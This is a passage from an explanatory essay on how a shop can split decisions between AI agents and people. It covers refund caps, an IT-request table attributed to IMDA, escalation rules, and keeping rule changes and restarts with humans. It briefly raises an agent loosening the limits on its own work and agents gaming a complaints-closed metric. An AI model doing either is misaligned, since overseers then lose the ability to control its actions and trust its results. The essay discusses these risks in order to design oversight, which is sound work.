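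The shop controls its agents' environment, so it can easily act on this advice. It can enforce the refund cap in its payment code and stop ranking its records agents by how many complaints they close. Nobody has that control on the open internet, so the essay's proposal is harder to carry out there. Even in the shop, someone has to choose the rules and deal with cases the rules don't cover.

### Dividing the work in the shop

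Dayos, a business automation company described in IMDA's framework, has already divided its decisions in this way. It uses an agent to handle its own IT requests, and it scored each type of request by how bad a mistake would be, whether the company could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step.

| Share of requests | Examples | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | Password resets, access requests | The agent, with an audit of some cases every two weeks |
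| 30% | Corrections to links between systems | The agent proposes, an engineer approves |
| 10% | Security changes, changes to permissions | People only |

The example shows that such a division is workable, but IMDA gives no error rates, so it doesn't show whether the division is safe. Sorting requests by type also has the same weakness as limiting each payment, because two requests from the lowest group might be harmful together.

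The shop should let its agents pay ordinary refunds, within limits on the totals. A person should make the decision if the courier's date and the order's date lead to different answers, or if a customer or case reaches its limit. A person should also approve any very large payment or permanent deletion beforehand. If agents' instructions conflict, the owner should choose which one applies. Only people should be able to change the rules, grant exemptions or restart the agents after a stop. A safety lead or a reviewer agent can recommend any of these decisions but shouldn't make them, because separating duties does little if an agent can loosen the limits on its own work.

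Suppose this sends 30 of every 1,000 requests to a person, who also checks 20 of the others at random. At four minutes each, those 50 cases take a little over three hours, while spending two minutes on every request would take more than 33. IMDA recommends refusing the action by default if nobody is available. A customer who is owed $2,000 may then have to wait until Monday, and the shop should tell her so.
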